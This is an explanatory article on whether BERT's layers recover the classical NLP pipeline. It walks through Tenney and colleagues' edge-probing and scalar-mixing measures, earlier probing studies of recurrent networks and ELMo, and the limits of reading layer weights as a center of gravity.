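# Whether BERT rediscovers the classical NLP pipeline across its layers

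## BERT's layers, the traditional pipeline and the probing method

BERT is a neural network for text that Google researchers released in 2018. It represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and recomputes those vectors in a stack of steps called layers. Older language-processing software also worked in steps, but programmers chose what each step did. One component tagged parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that this information becomes readable in BERT's vectors in the same order, with parts of speech lowest in the stack and coreference highest.

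It would be surprising if BERT rediscovered the classical pipeline, because its training included none of the pipeline's linguistic labels. It learned by guessing hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. Tenney and colleagues wanted to know whether such a model learns the abstractions that linguists think language requires, or only very complicated statistics about which words occur together. Later researchers have disputed whether the stages appear in a clean order, and they disagree mostly about what the measurements can detect.

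### The traditional pipeline

A pipeline runs its analyses in a fixed sequence and stores each result where later steps can use it. The 2019 paper cites Stanford CoreNLP as its example, the toolkit that Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues describe in *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (2014). What the steps add is easiest to follow on one sentence, "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", which comes from Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*

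CoreNLP first splits the text into sentences and tokens (words and punctuation marks). A tagger then assigns each token its part of speech, so "brand" is tagged as a noun. Next, the parser groups tokens into nested phrases, or constituents, and labels them, so "is a global brand" is a verb phrase. It also produces dependencies, which link each word to the word that governs it, such as "global" to "brand", which it modifies. Entity recognition finds names and classifies them by type, here "Disney" as an organization. Semantic role labeling takes a predicate, usually a verb, and labels each phrase's role in relation to it. With "is" as the predicate, "The important thing about Disney" is labeled Arg1. The numbered roles are clearer with a verb of action. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is Arg0, the one who pushes, and John is Arg1, the one pushed. Finally, coreference resolution links "it" to "Disney".

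Some of these steps depend on earlier ones. In the usage example on Stanford NLP's *Coreference Resolution* page, the rule-based coreference component runs after tagging, entity recognition and parsing, and its output links the head words of phrases, which can be found from a parse. CoreNLP has no semantic role component, but systems that assigned semantic roles commonly started from a parse. Tenney and colleagues point out in the edge-probing paper that the roles closest to the verb depend heavily on sentence structure.

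Other parts of the order are convention. CoreNLP runs entity recognition before parsing, while the 2019 paper puts parsing first. Neither step needs the other, and one of the sample commands given by Manning and colleagues runs the parser without entity recognition. CoreNLP also sets no order between constituents and dependencies, because a single component produces both, and by 2015 Stanford NLP also offered a separate dependency parser that produces no constituents. The sequence that the 2019 paper compares with BERT (part of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles, coreference) is therefore sensible, but only some of its ordering is necessary. A departure from it on entities, for example, is weaker evidence against a pipeline in BERT than finding coreference below part of speech would be.

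Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, call it naive to suppose that the field ever had one classical pipeline. The pioneers of machine translation already described separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they wanted each stage to leave as much ambiguity as possible for the next to resolve. On their account, the strict version arrived only in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when language technologists relied heavily on classical logic and psychologists were proposing that the mind processes sentences in separate modules. Its proponents qualified it almost at once, describing the stages as "incremental" or "highly flexible". This history does not refute the 2019 finding, which concerns an average order, but it does mean that a network that keeps several readings available, or revises an early one, may be closer to the older thinking about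 language processing than the textbook diagram is.

### What a BERT layer takes in and puts out

BERT splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into several pieces. Its input for each piece is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input passages it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

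Each BERT layer takes in one vector per word piece and outputs one vector of the same length for each. It first applies self-attention, which computes a set of weights for each position and uses them to combine information from all positions in the text. This is the only step in which information passes between words. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the vector for "it" can take up information from "Disney" on its left and "brand" on its right, whereas the otherwise similar GPT model of 2018 could use only what came before. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a property computed in a low layer can remain in the vectors far up the stack without further processing by higher layers. This is one reason why a property that is readable at layer 10 was not necessarily computed there.

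Tenney and colleagues label the successive sets of vectors H(0) through H(L), where L is the number of layers. Layer 0 consists of the word-piece embeddings before any context is added, so its vector for "it" contains nothing about Disney, and a classifier given that vector can base its predictions only on the word itself.

The smaller version of the model, BERT-base, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, and the larger, BERT-large, has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues trained both on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They randomly selected 15% of the word pieces for the model to predict, replacing most of them with a placeholder. They also gave the model pairs of passages, half of them consecutive in the source text and half paired at random. "BERT Rediscovers the Classical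 NLP Pipeline" bases its main results on BERT-large and reports the same general order of linguistic tasks across the layers of BERT-base.

People normally use BERT by fine-tuning it, which means adding an output layer for their task and adjusting all of the network's parameters on labeled examples. Researchers studying what BERT has already learned cannot fine-tune it, because training on part-of-speech tags, for example, would let the network rearrange its vectors to suit those tags. Tenney and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier, known as a probe, on top of it. They acknowledge in their edge-probing paper that some information may be present in a form that is hard to access without fine-tuning.

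### Edge probing

Probes existed before 2019, but many of them used a single vector for a whole sentence, so their success didn't show whether the information was located at the relevant word or elsewhere. Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing, which narrows down the location. Every task has the same format: given one or two marked stretches of text (spans), the probe predicts the label of the span or of the relation between the two. This relation is the "edge" in the name, as in a graph. For the coreference question about "Disney" and "it", the procedure runs as follows.

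1. The annotated corpus supplies the two spans, [Disney] and [it]. The probe does not have to find them.
2. BERT processes the whole sentence and yields its vectors. If BERT has split a word into pieces, the span covers all of them. A probe with access to several layers takes a weighted average of their vectors.
3. A learned linear map shrinks each vector inside the spans to 256 numbers. The first and second span have separate maps, so the probe can extract different things from, say, a verb and its object.
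4. The probe pools each span into one vector. It computes a score for every token in the span, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum.
5. It joins the two pooled vectors end to end and passes them through a two-layer network, which outputs a probability for each possible label.

Pooling matters only for spans of more than one token. Suppose the tokens of "a global brand" received scores of 0, 1 and 2. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, would give weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The phrase's vector would be the sum of the token vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts the maps, the scores and the small network while BERT stays fixed. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so several labels can be true at once and researchers can score any label by itself.

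Restricting the probe to the spans is important because it has no access to the vectors for "is that" or "a global brand". If the probe uses information about the rest of the sentence, BERT must already have encoded that information in the vectors at the two positions available to the probe.

Step 1 makes the probe's task easier than a real parser's. Finding the spans is a large part of parsing. A parser has to identify "is a global brand" as a phrase, and a dependency parser has to identify which word governs which. The probe is given both and supplies only the label. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against comparing their scores with those of complete systems. In the 2019 claim, "parsing" therefore means labeling phrases and links that human annotators had already marked.

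The pipeline paper uses eight tasks from the edge-probing suite. The table gives each task's dataset and its size. It also gives two BERT-large scores from the edge-probing paper, one for a probe that uses only layer 0 and one for a probe that averages over all layers.

| Task | Given to the probe | Possible labels | Dataset | Training targets | F1, layer 0 only | F1, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
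| Part of speech | one token | 48 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 2.1 million | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | one phrase | 30 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 1.9 million | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | a token and its head | 49 | English Web Treebank | 204,000 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | one name or other entity | 18 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 128,000 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | a predicate and an argument | 66 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 599,000 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
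| Coreference | two mentions | 2 | OntoNotes 5.0 | 248,000 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | a predicate and an argument's head | 18 | SPR1 | 7,600 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relation classification | two mentions | 19 | SemEval 2010 Task 8 | 6,900 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Every task is scored with micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions on all labels and computes 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the labels the probe correctly assigned, FP those it wrongly assigned, and FN those it missed. A probe with 90 correct assignments, 10 wrong ones and 20 misses scores 180/210, or 85.7 on the table's scale. Using the same formula makes tasks convenient to compare, but pooling lets frequent labels dominate the score.

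Semantic role labeling represents "semantics" in the pipeline order, but it is largely a task of identifying subjects and objects. More than two thirds of its training targets are core roles, such as the pusher and the pushed, which are the roles most closely tied to syntax. Most of the rest are roles such as purpose, cause and negation. Context from BERT-large raises the score on core roles from 76.3 to 94.6, but on the other roles only from 76.9 to 86.9.

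The gap between the last two columns is only 4.7 points for entities, because the type of most names is clear without context. Any claim about the layer at which context makes entity types readable depends on those 4.7 points. For relation classification, the gap is 26.2 points.

Two of the eight tasks, semantic proto-roles and relation classification, are not part of the traditional sequence. Semantic proto-roles break a role such as "agent" into separate properties, such as whether the one who pushes is aware of pushing, and several can hold at once. Relation classification identifies how two things mentioned in a sentence are connected. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", pressure is the cause and burst is the effect. CoreNLP added an optional relation extractor in late 2014, but the order given in the 2019 paper includes neither task. Both tasks also have far smaller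 training sets than the others. Relation classification may require less understanding than it appears to, since a word like "caused" reveals the answer. When Tenney and colleagues added a plain list of the words in the sentence to a context-free probe, the probe recovered more than 70% of the gain that an earlier network, ELMo, had brought on this task.

### Limits that the 2019 authors stated

Tenney and colleagues describe the pipeline paper as exploratory. They examined one encoder, BERT, in its standard English versions, and say that further work must establish how far the trends hold elsewhere. They also list two limits of any method that inspects a network's internal vectors. A probe may miss a pattern that is present in a form it cannot extract, and finding a pattern does not show how the network uses it. They therefore recommend combining such analysis with behavioral studies, which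 test what a model does with carefully chosen sentences.

The abstract of the same paper makes a stronger, causal claim when it refers to "the regions responsible for each step". Because of the second limit, this evidence cannot support that claim. If a probe labels coreference correctly from the vectors of layer 16, those vectors contain enough information to assign the label, but the probe cannot show whether BERT uses that information when it predicts a hidden word.

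## Earlier evidence from recurrent networks and ELMo

The pipeline paper by Tenney and colleagues cites two studies from 2018 as evidence that language models encode more complex structures in higher layers. Most of the networks in those studies were recurrent. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM, processes a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state at each word. When recurrent layers are stacked, the states of one layer are the input to the next. Most of the networks described below process the sentence in both directions and join the two states at each word, which gives one vector per word per layer, as in BERT.

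Work from these years supports two claims that are easy to confuse. First, a network performs better when its designers train a simple task at a low layer and a harder task at a higher one. Second, linguistic information becomes ordered by depth even when nobody assigns tasks to layers. Only the second claim bears directly on the 2019 finding, because BERT's designers assigned no part of the pipeline to any layer.

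### Training simple tasks at lower layers

The evidence about supervision comes from *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers* (Søgaard and Goldberg, 2016). In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks from labeled data. The earlier deep systems that Søgaard and Goldberg knew of all applied the labels for every task at the outermost layer. Their deep bidirectional recurrent network could take the labels for different tasks at different layers.

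Søgaard and Goldberg worked on chunking, which divides a sentence into short, non-nested phrases, and on CCG supertagging, which gives each word a grammatical category so detailed that few parses remain possible. They added part-of-speech tagging to each as a helper task. Attaching the part-of-speech labels to the lowest layer was consistently better than attaching them to the top layer. With the labels at the lowest layer, tagging errors adjust only that layer, and the layers above can use the result while serving the main task alone. Søgaard and Goldberg argue along these lines for keeping low-level tasks at lower layers.

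The researchers chose to supervise part of speech at a lower layer than chunking and supertagging, and the gain shows that this design helps those two tasks. Without such supervision, a network might still spread part-of-speech information evenly over all its layers.

### Four levels of syntax in four-layer networks

In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) probed what each layer had learned without training particular layers on syntactic labels. For each word, they predicted the part of speech and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent phrases in the parse tree. In "it is a global brand", for example, "brand" is a noun. Its parent is the noun phrase "a global brand", its grandparent is the verb phrase "is a global brand", and its great-grandparent is the whole clause.

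They compared networks trained for dependency parsing, semantic role labeling, English-German translation and language modeling, which here means predicting the next word in one direction and the previous word in the other. Each network had four layers, counting the semantic role network's eight one-directional layers as four pairs. For each layer, they trained a separate probe, a classifier with one hidden layer of 300 units. The table gives the most accurate layer, with its accuracy in percent in brackets. Guessing each word's most frequent label would score 88.0, 81.9, 54.2 and 45.1 on the four probing tasks.

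| Network trained for | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 0 (99.9) | 3 (93.8) | 4 (82.5) | 4 (71.8) |
| Semantic role labeling | 1 (90.6) | 2 (88.9) | 3 (75.5) | 3 (64.5) |
| Translation | 1 (92.7) | 3 (90.9) | 4 (77.8) | 4 (67.5) |
| Language modeling | 2 (93.6) | 2 (92.3) | 2 (78.6) | 2 (64.2) |

In the top three rows, larger phrases peak at higher layers, as Blevins and colleagues describe. The parser's 99.9 at layer 0 means little because the parser receives correct part-of-speech tags as input. The language model is the network most like BERT because it alone learned from plain text without labels or translations. All four of its peaks are at layer 2.

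The language model does show an order in how much of each task's accuracy gain comes from layer 1. Part-of-speech accuracy rises from 86.1 at layer 0 to 90.9 at layer 1 and 93.6 at layer 2, so layer 1 supplies about 65% of the total rise. Its share is 54% for parents, 39% for grandparents and 21% for great-grandparents. Blevins and colleagues report a correspondence between depth in the network and depth in the parse tree "in every case", but in the language model this holds only for how fast accuracy rises, not for the layer where it peaks.

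The peaks also differ in how much accuracy falls after them. In the semantic role network, part-of-speech accuracy falls from 90.6 at layer 1 to 53.9 at layer 4. In the translation network, it drops only from 92.7 to about 92 and stays there, so part-of-speech information can still be decoded from the higher layers.

Another experiment tested whether a classifier could distinguish a word and its governing word from a random pair of words. The language model did best at layer 3, with 80% accuracy, one layer above its part-of-speech peak. The translation network did best at layer 1, with 73%, and its accuracy fell to 63% above that layer, although its accuracy on grandparent phrases kept rising to the top layer. Even within syntax, the order depended on which structure the researchers tested.

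Blevins and colleagues suggest that each layer may use the simpler syntax in the layer below to build something more abstract. They did not test this explanation, for example by removing part-of-speech information from a low layer and checking whether phrase labels became harder to predict from higher layers.

### Local syntax low, pronouns high

The other study the pipeline paper builds on, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), extends the comparison beyond syntax and recurrent networks. It examined bidirectional language models with different architectures, all trained on the same large collection of news text. One was ELMo, which has two LSTM layers on top of a context-free word vector computed from the word's letters. The others were a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer (the attention-based design that BERT also uses) and a 16-layer convolutional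 network, which combines each word with its neighbors in fixed-width windows. The layer-by-layer comparison covers only these last three.

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict part of speech. Accuracy peaked at layer 1 of the LSTM, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network, with values between 97.2% and 97.4%. To identify constituents, they used a linear classifier to label every possible span and a separate step to assemble the labels into a tree. The best layers reached an F1 near 80, compared with 18.1 for context-free GloVe vectors. These layers were at the same depth as the best layers for part of speech, or higher in the network.

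The coreference test used no trained classifier. It covered 904 sentences that contain both a pronoun and the expression it refers to. Peters and colleagues took the pronoun's vector and subtracted the average vector of the smallest phrase around it, because local syntax otherwise dominates the comparison. They then chose the earlier noun with the most similar vector, among nouns that matched the pronoun in number. This method found the right noun 52% to 57% of the time at the best layers, which were near the top of each network. Always choosing the first noun that matches in number scores 47%, and a leading coreference system of the time scored 64%.

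In all three architectures, part of speech peaked in low layers and coreference in high layers, with constituents in between or level with one of them. The coreference result is harder to compare with the other two because it was measured by the similarity of whole vectors rather than by a trained classifier, which can pick out information that occupies a small part of a vector. A low layer could therefore contain the link between "it" and "Disney" without making their vectors similar.

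Peters and colleagues explain the order by how much context each task needs. Phrase structure needs more than part of speech, and coreference usually needs more still. A network that gathers information from further away at each layer would produce the same order without a pipeline, whatever the linguistic task.

They also describe the word vectors below the first contextual layer as exclusively about morphology, the form of words, based on a test with analogies. The four-layer LSTM's word vectors solved 74.2% of grammatical analogies (bird is to birds as goat is to goats) but only 11.5% of those about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway). The transformer's word vectors solved 48.8% of the analogies about meaning, so "exclusively" is too strong for the architecture closest to BERT.

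### Layer by layer in ELMo and the early transformers

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, probed the same two LSTMs and six-layer transformer, along with GPT and both sizes of BERT. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer for each of 17 tasks. For relations between two words, the classifier received both words' vectors and their elementwise product. The table shows which layer scored highest on each of six of these tasks. Semantic dependencies, which link words by their relation in meaning, are the closest in the set to semantic roles.

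| Task | ELMo, 2 layers | LSTM, 4 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | GPT, 12 layers | BERT-base, 12 layers | BERT-large, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 and 5 | 6 | 13 and 14 |
| Grandparent phrase | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Syntactic dependency label (Penn Treebank) | 1 | 1 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Named entities | 1 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 17 |
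| Semantic dependency label | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Coreference | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 21 |

The tasks show hardly any order across ELMo's layers. Layer 1 was the best single layer in 19 of 21 comparisons, which include two versions of several tasks. The exceptions were the semantic roles that prepositions mark, where layer 2 led by 1.3 points, and coreference, where layer 0 was best. *Exploring the Combination of Contextual Word Embeddings and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) recounts the original ELMo paper's observation that the first LSTM layer seemed better at syntax and the second at semantics. The preposition result fits that description, but the result for semantic dependencies does not, with scores of 93.3 at layer 1 and 90.2 at layer 2. ELMo has only two contextual layers in any case, so the five pipeline steps could not each occupy a different one.

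Peters and colleagues had found coreference near the top of the four-layer LSTM, but when Liu and colleagues tested the same network, it scored 73.6 on coreference at layer 0 and 68.4 at layer 4. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the reversal. Peters and colleagues used only pronouns, whose form reveals little about what they refer to, while Liu and colleagues included all kinds of mentions. Two mentions of "Disney" can be matched by the word alone, and context-free GloVe vectors already scored 73.0. Whether coreference appeared to be a high-layer property of this LSTM therefore depended on the kind of mention and the method used to read coreference from the network.

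The transformers do spread the tasks across their layers. BERT-large has part of speech at the low end and coreference at the high end, as the pipeline predicts. Its coreference score climbs from 75.9 at layer 17 to 80.5 at layer 19. The tasks in between are less orderly. Semantic dependencies peak one layer below syntactic ones, but such small gaps deserve little weight, because part-of-speech accuracy varies by less than half a point between layers 12 and 18. GPT departs further from the pipeline, with coreference peaking at layer 5, before syntactic dependencies at layer 8.

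Liu and colleagues retrained a word predictor on each layer of the three ELMo-style models. In the LSTMs, higher layers were generally better at predicting neighboring words, the task the networks had been trained on, and worse on the linguistic probes. The transformer showed no such steady trend. The researchers conclude that some aspects of meaning appear in high layers because they happen to help with word prediction, and doubt that those layers exist to encode meaning. On this view, coreference near the top of BERT would be a by-product of predicting hidden words, and there would be no reason to expect the other pipeline steps to appear in order in the layers below.

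ELMo's two LSTM layers also outperformed layer 0 only when the model was trained on a lot of text. When Liu and colleagues trained it only on the Penn Treebank, a much smaller corpus, layer 0 averaged 66.5 across their target tasks, and the LSTM layers averaged 65.9 and 65.8. The version trained on the large news collection averaged 64.4 at layer 0, 79.1 at layer 1 and 77.7 at layer 2.

### ELMo's weak grasp of coreference

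Researchers can test whether coreference belongs at the top of the order only in a network that encodes it reasonably well. In their edge-probing paper, Tenney and colleagues found that ELMo encoded coreference only partly. A probe using ELMo's word vectors without context scored 75.3 on OntoNotes coreference, and a probe using all of ELMo's layers scored 84.0. BERT-large scored 91.4, reducing ELMo's remaining error by more than 40%.

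A harder test used sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar doesn't determine who "they" are. ELMo scored 54.3 without context and 53.5 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. BERT-large averaged 61.4, plus or minus about six points.

They also asked how much of ELMo's advantage came from nearby words. A probe given context-free vectors for two words on either side recovered 79% of the gain from full ELMo, averaged over tasks, and it matched full ELMo on constituents. It fell further short on coreference, which suggests that ELMo's modest gain there came largely from more distant words. When the researchers replaced ELMo's trained weights above layer 0 with random ones, the architecture alone still improved on the context-free vectors, but over 70% of the full improvement depended on training.

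The 8.7-point gain on coreference contrasts with the results of Liu and colleagues, whose linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's contextual layers than on its word vectors. That probe reached only 73.2 even with a mix of the layers, so mixing alone does not explain the gap. The edge probe's hidden layer, its use of whole mentions, and the two studies' different choices of negative examples could each contribute.

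The edge-probing scores for ELMo combine its layers, so they cannot show where in the model coreference is encoded. Tenney and colleagues later examined the weights their probes gave to ELMo's layers and found that layer 1 was the most informative for every task, though the weights were only weakly concentrated for coreference. BERT gave them many more layers to compare and a much stronger coreference signal to locate.

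## The first measure: mixing weights and their center of gravity

The probe in the 2019 paper can use all of BERT's layers at once, and it learns during training how much weight to give each one. Tenney and colleagues used these mixing weights as their first measure of where BERT holds each kind of linguistic information. They took the technique, called scalar mixing, from ELMo, which used it to combine several layers into a single vector for another system to use.

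### From scores to a center of gravity

For each task, the probe has one adjustable score a(ℓ) for every layer ℓ, from layer 0 to the top layer L. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

s(ℓ) = exp(a(ℓ)) / ( exp(a(0)) + exp(a(1)) + … + exp(a(L)) )

The weights are always positive and sum to one. The probe uses them to combine the vectors h(0) to h(L) of a token into one vector, which it multiplies by a learned scaling factor γ:

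h = γ × ( s(0)·h(0) + s(1)·h(1) + … + s(L)·h(L) )

The rest of the probe receives only this mixed vector. Training adjusts the scores and γ together with the probe's other parameters. The center of gravity then summarizes the weights as an average layer number:

center of gravity = 0·s(0) + 1·s(1) + 2·s(2) + … + L·s(L)

The calculation is easy to do by hand for an imaginary encoder with four layers above layer 0.

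| Layer | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Layer × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |

Suppose the first number in the vector for "it" is 1, 1, 0, 3 and 2 at the five successive layers. Before multiplication by γ, the first number of the mixed vector is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.8. The center of gravity is 2.5, slightly below layer 3, which has the largest weight. A probe with nearly half its weight on layer 1 and nearly half on layer 4 would also have a center of about 2.5, although it would barely use the layers in between.

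Tenney and colleagues interpret a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. But the weights are relative. They sum to one whether BERT encodes a task well or badly, so their center of gravity does not measure the total amount of information about the task.

The 2019 paper uses scalar mixing because it adds few parameters to the probe, only 25 scores and γ for BERT-large. If the probe instead received all 25 vectors joined end to end, the linear map that shrinks them to 256 numbers would grow from about 262,000 parameters to 6.6 million. But with scalar mixing, the probe has to use the same linear map for every layer, even if layer 5 and layer 15 encode a word's part of speech along different directions. The probe may therefore give little weight to a layer that contains plenty of the information but encodes it in an unusual form.

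Because very different sets of weights can have the same center, Tenney and colleagues also report how far the weights are from uniform. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

K = sum over all layers of s(ℓ) × log( (L + 1) × s(ℓ) )

K is zero when all weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on fewer layers. In the example, equal weights would be 0.2 each. Layers 0 and 1 have half that and layer 3 has twice that, so with logarithms to base 2, K = −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.2 bits. The probe that splits its weight between layers 1 and 4 has the same center as the example but a different K, about 1.3 bits. Swapping the weights of any two layers leaves K unchanged, so K does not show which layers have the weight.

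### The 2019 results

In BERT-large, the mixing weights cluster in layers 9 to 20. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who probed each layer separately, without mixing. On the six tasks compared earlier, their probes did best between layers 13 and 21.

Tenney and colleagues report that both of their measures show the pipeline order, with constituents before dependencies. The order listed in their results section omits entities. Their abstract and conference poster place entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the mixing weights for entities concentrate only weakly, in high layers. The weights therefore give little support for placing entity recognition at a definite point in the sequence.

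K also differs between tasks. The weights for syntactic tasks tend to concentrate on a few layers, while those for semantic tasks generally spread across the network and are close to uniform for relation classification and semantic proto-roles. Coreference does not fit this division well, because Tenney and colleagues contrast its weights in BERT with the weakly concentrated ones they found in ELMo.

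The 2019 paper suggests that the weights may be spread out because BERT has difficulty representing the right abstractions for these tasks, or because semantic information is inherently harder to localize, and it does not choose between the two explanations. The size of the training sets could also matter, since relation classification and proto-roles have fewer than 8,000 training targets each, against about two million for part of speech. If the scores start out equal, the weights start out uniform, and a small training set gives the probe few examples to change them. Training a part-of-speech probe on equally few words would test this explanation, but the paper does not report such a probe.

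Training-set size cannot explain the whole difference between syntax and semantics, because dependencies and coreference each have only about a third as many training targets as semantic roles. The coreference figure uses the corrected count of 207,830 from jiant's *Edge Probing*, the project page for the code behind the edge-probing and pipeline papers.

BERT-base shows the same general order as BERT-large. The most important layers for a task also lie at about the same relative height in both models, which Tenney and colleagues call a "stretching effect". For example, a task whose weights cluster around layer 8 of 12 should cluster around layer 16 of 24. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. If each step of a pipeline needed a fixed number of layers, the larger model could finish the early steps at the same layer numbers as the smaller one and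 have layers left over at the top. The inference depends on the shape of the weights as well as their centers, because uniform weights would also put the center halfway up both models.

In ELMo, the weights favored layer 1 for every task, so they showed no order among the tasks. For relation classification and proto-roles, the weights were only weakly concentrated, as in BERT.

### Why a task without a location looks like a middle-layer task

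If the probe gives each of BERT-large's layers from 0 to 24 the same weight, 1/25, the center of gravity is

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + 24) / 25 = 300 / 25 = 12.

A task that has no particular location in the network therefore receives the same center as a task whose information lies entirely at layer 12. Relation classification and proto-roles have centers close to 12 because their weights are nearly uniform, so those centers are not evidence that BERT handles the two tasks in its middle layers. Uniform weights give a center of L/2, which is 6 for BERT-base and 1 for ELMo. ELMo's center would be the same for a task that depends entirely on layer 1 and a task that uses all three sets of vectors equally.

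Most tasks lie between these extremes, and their center depends on both where the weight is concentrated and how much of it is concentrated there. Suppose a probe puts a share p of its weight on layer 18 and spreads the rest evenly over all layers. Its center is 18p + 12(1 − p), which is 16.8 when p is 0.8 and 13.2 when p is 0.2. The weights peak at the same layer in both cases, but the centers differ by 3.6 layers. A task whose weights are spread evenly over layers 9 to 20, with none elsewhere, has a center of 14.5, only 2.5 layers above the center for weights spread evenly over all layers.

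This pull toward the middle probably did not create the pipeline order in the 2019 results. Semantic tasks come late in that order and tend to have more spread-out weights. If their information lies above layer 12, the spread lowers their centers, which is more likely to hide a pipeline order than to produce one. The pull may contribute to the weak correlation that Niu and colleagues found between the center of gravity and the pipeline order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), since they included relation classification and proto-roles.

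K helps guard against this misreading. The center gives almost no information about location when K is near zero and more when K is larger, but even then a reader needs the individual weights to see whether they form one peak or several.

### Vector length changes the weights

A layer contributes its weight times its vector to the mix, so the length of the vector (its norm) matters as much as the weight. Suppose a probe mixes only two layers, and the vectors have length 2 at layer 1 and length 10 at layer 2. With weights of 0.5 each, layer 1 contributes a vector of length 1 and layer 2 contributes one of length 5. For equal contributions, the weights must satisfy

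2 × s(1) = 10 × s(2), with s(1) + s(2) = 1,

which gives s(1) = 5/6 and s(2) = 1/6. The center of gravity is then 1.17, although the two layers contribute equally and a fair average would be 1.5. A reader who took the weights at face value would conclude that layer 1 held most of the information.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, raised this problem after finding that vector lengths are roughly constant across the layers of BERT-base but differ widely across those of XLNet, another encoder. The effect in BERT should therefore be modest, though not necessarily negligible. If the vectors in layers 13 to 24 of BERT-large were 20% longer than those in layers 0 to 12, a probe that drew equally on all layers would have a center of gravity of 11.4 instead of 12.

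The distortion affects comparisons between tasks less than comparisons between layers. If part of speech and coreference both use layer 15, the length of that layer's vectors affects its weight for both tasks. Two tasks can still end up in the wrong order when only one has concentrated weights. In the same hypothetical model, a task that draws equally on layers 11 and 12 alone has a center of 11.5, because the vectors in both layers are equally long. A task that draws equally on all layers should have a higher center, at 12, but the difference in vector length lowers it to 11.4. Small differences in length could therefore determine the order of tasks whose centers are less than a layer apart.

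One remedy is to normalize the vectors, rescaling each layer to a common size before mixing. The 2019 experiments more likely skipped this step, since the paper's formula doesn't include it, but this is uncertain. The formula matches the ScalarMix module of AllenNLP, a software library for language processing, in which normalization is optional and off by default. The jiant page directs readers to a frozen version of the code for reproducing both papers and to a script that extracts the mixing weights, but it does not mention normalization.

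If so, the published weights reflect vector length as well as usefulness to the probe. Researchers could correct for much of this by multiplying each layer's weight by the average length of its vectors and dividing each result by the total, which requires no new probes. In the two-layer example, this turns weights of 5/6 and 1/6 back into 0.5 and 0.5.

If the experiments did normalize the vectors, differences in overall length would no longer explain the weights, but the weights would still not measure information directly. Most of a vector's length may come from features unrelated to the task, so equally long vectors from two layers can still differ in how strong their part-of-speech signal is. The layer with the stronger signal needs less weight to contribute the same amount.

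### Similar layers can trade weight

Each BERT layer adds its input to its output, so neighboring layers tend to have similar vectors. If layers 12 and 13 had identical vectors, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same mix and the same predictions as weights of 0.2 and 0.2, and it would be impossible to tell from the data which pair of weights was right.

Real layers are not identical, but moving weight between similar ones changes the mix only slightly. If two vectors have length 10 and their difference has length 1, moving 0.2 of the weight from one to the other changes the mix by a vector of length 0.2, or 2% of either vector's length. If the layers are adjacent, the center of gravity also moves by only 0.2. The center is more uncertain when many consecutive layers are similar. Moving the same weight from layer 12 to layer 18 raises the center by 1.2, and the rest of the probe may be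 able to compensate for the change in the mix. The 2019 paper describes no repeated training runs that would show how much the centers vary.

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) trained probes on a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT and found that the weights mostly form smooth curves when arranged by layer, rather than scattering at random among similar layers. The probe isn't given the order of the layers, so its design doesn't force neighboring layers to have similar weights. They conclude that BERT gradually adds and removes information useful for the tasks, and that the mixing weights are sensitive to these changes.

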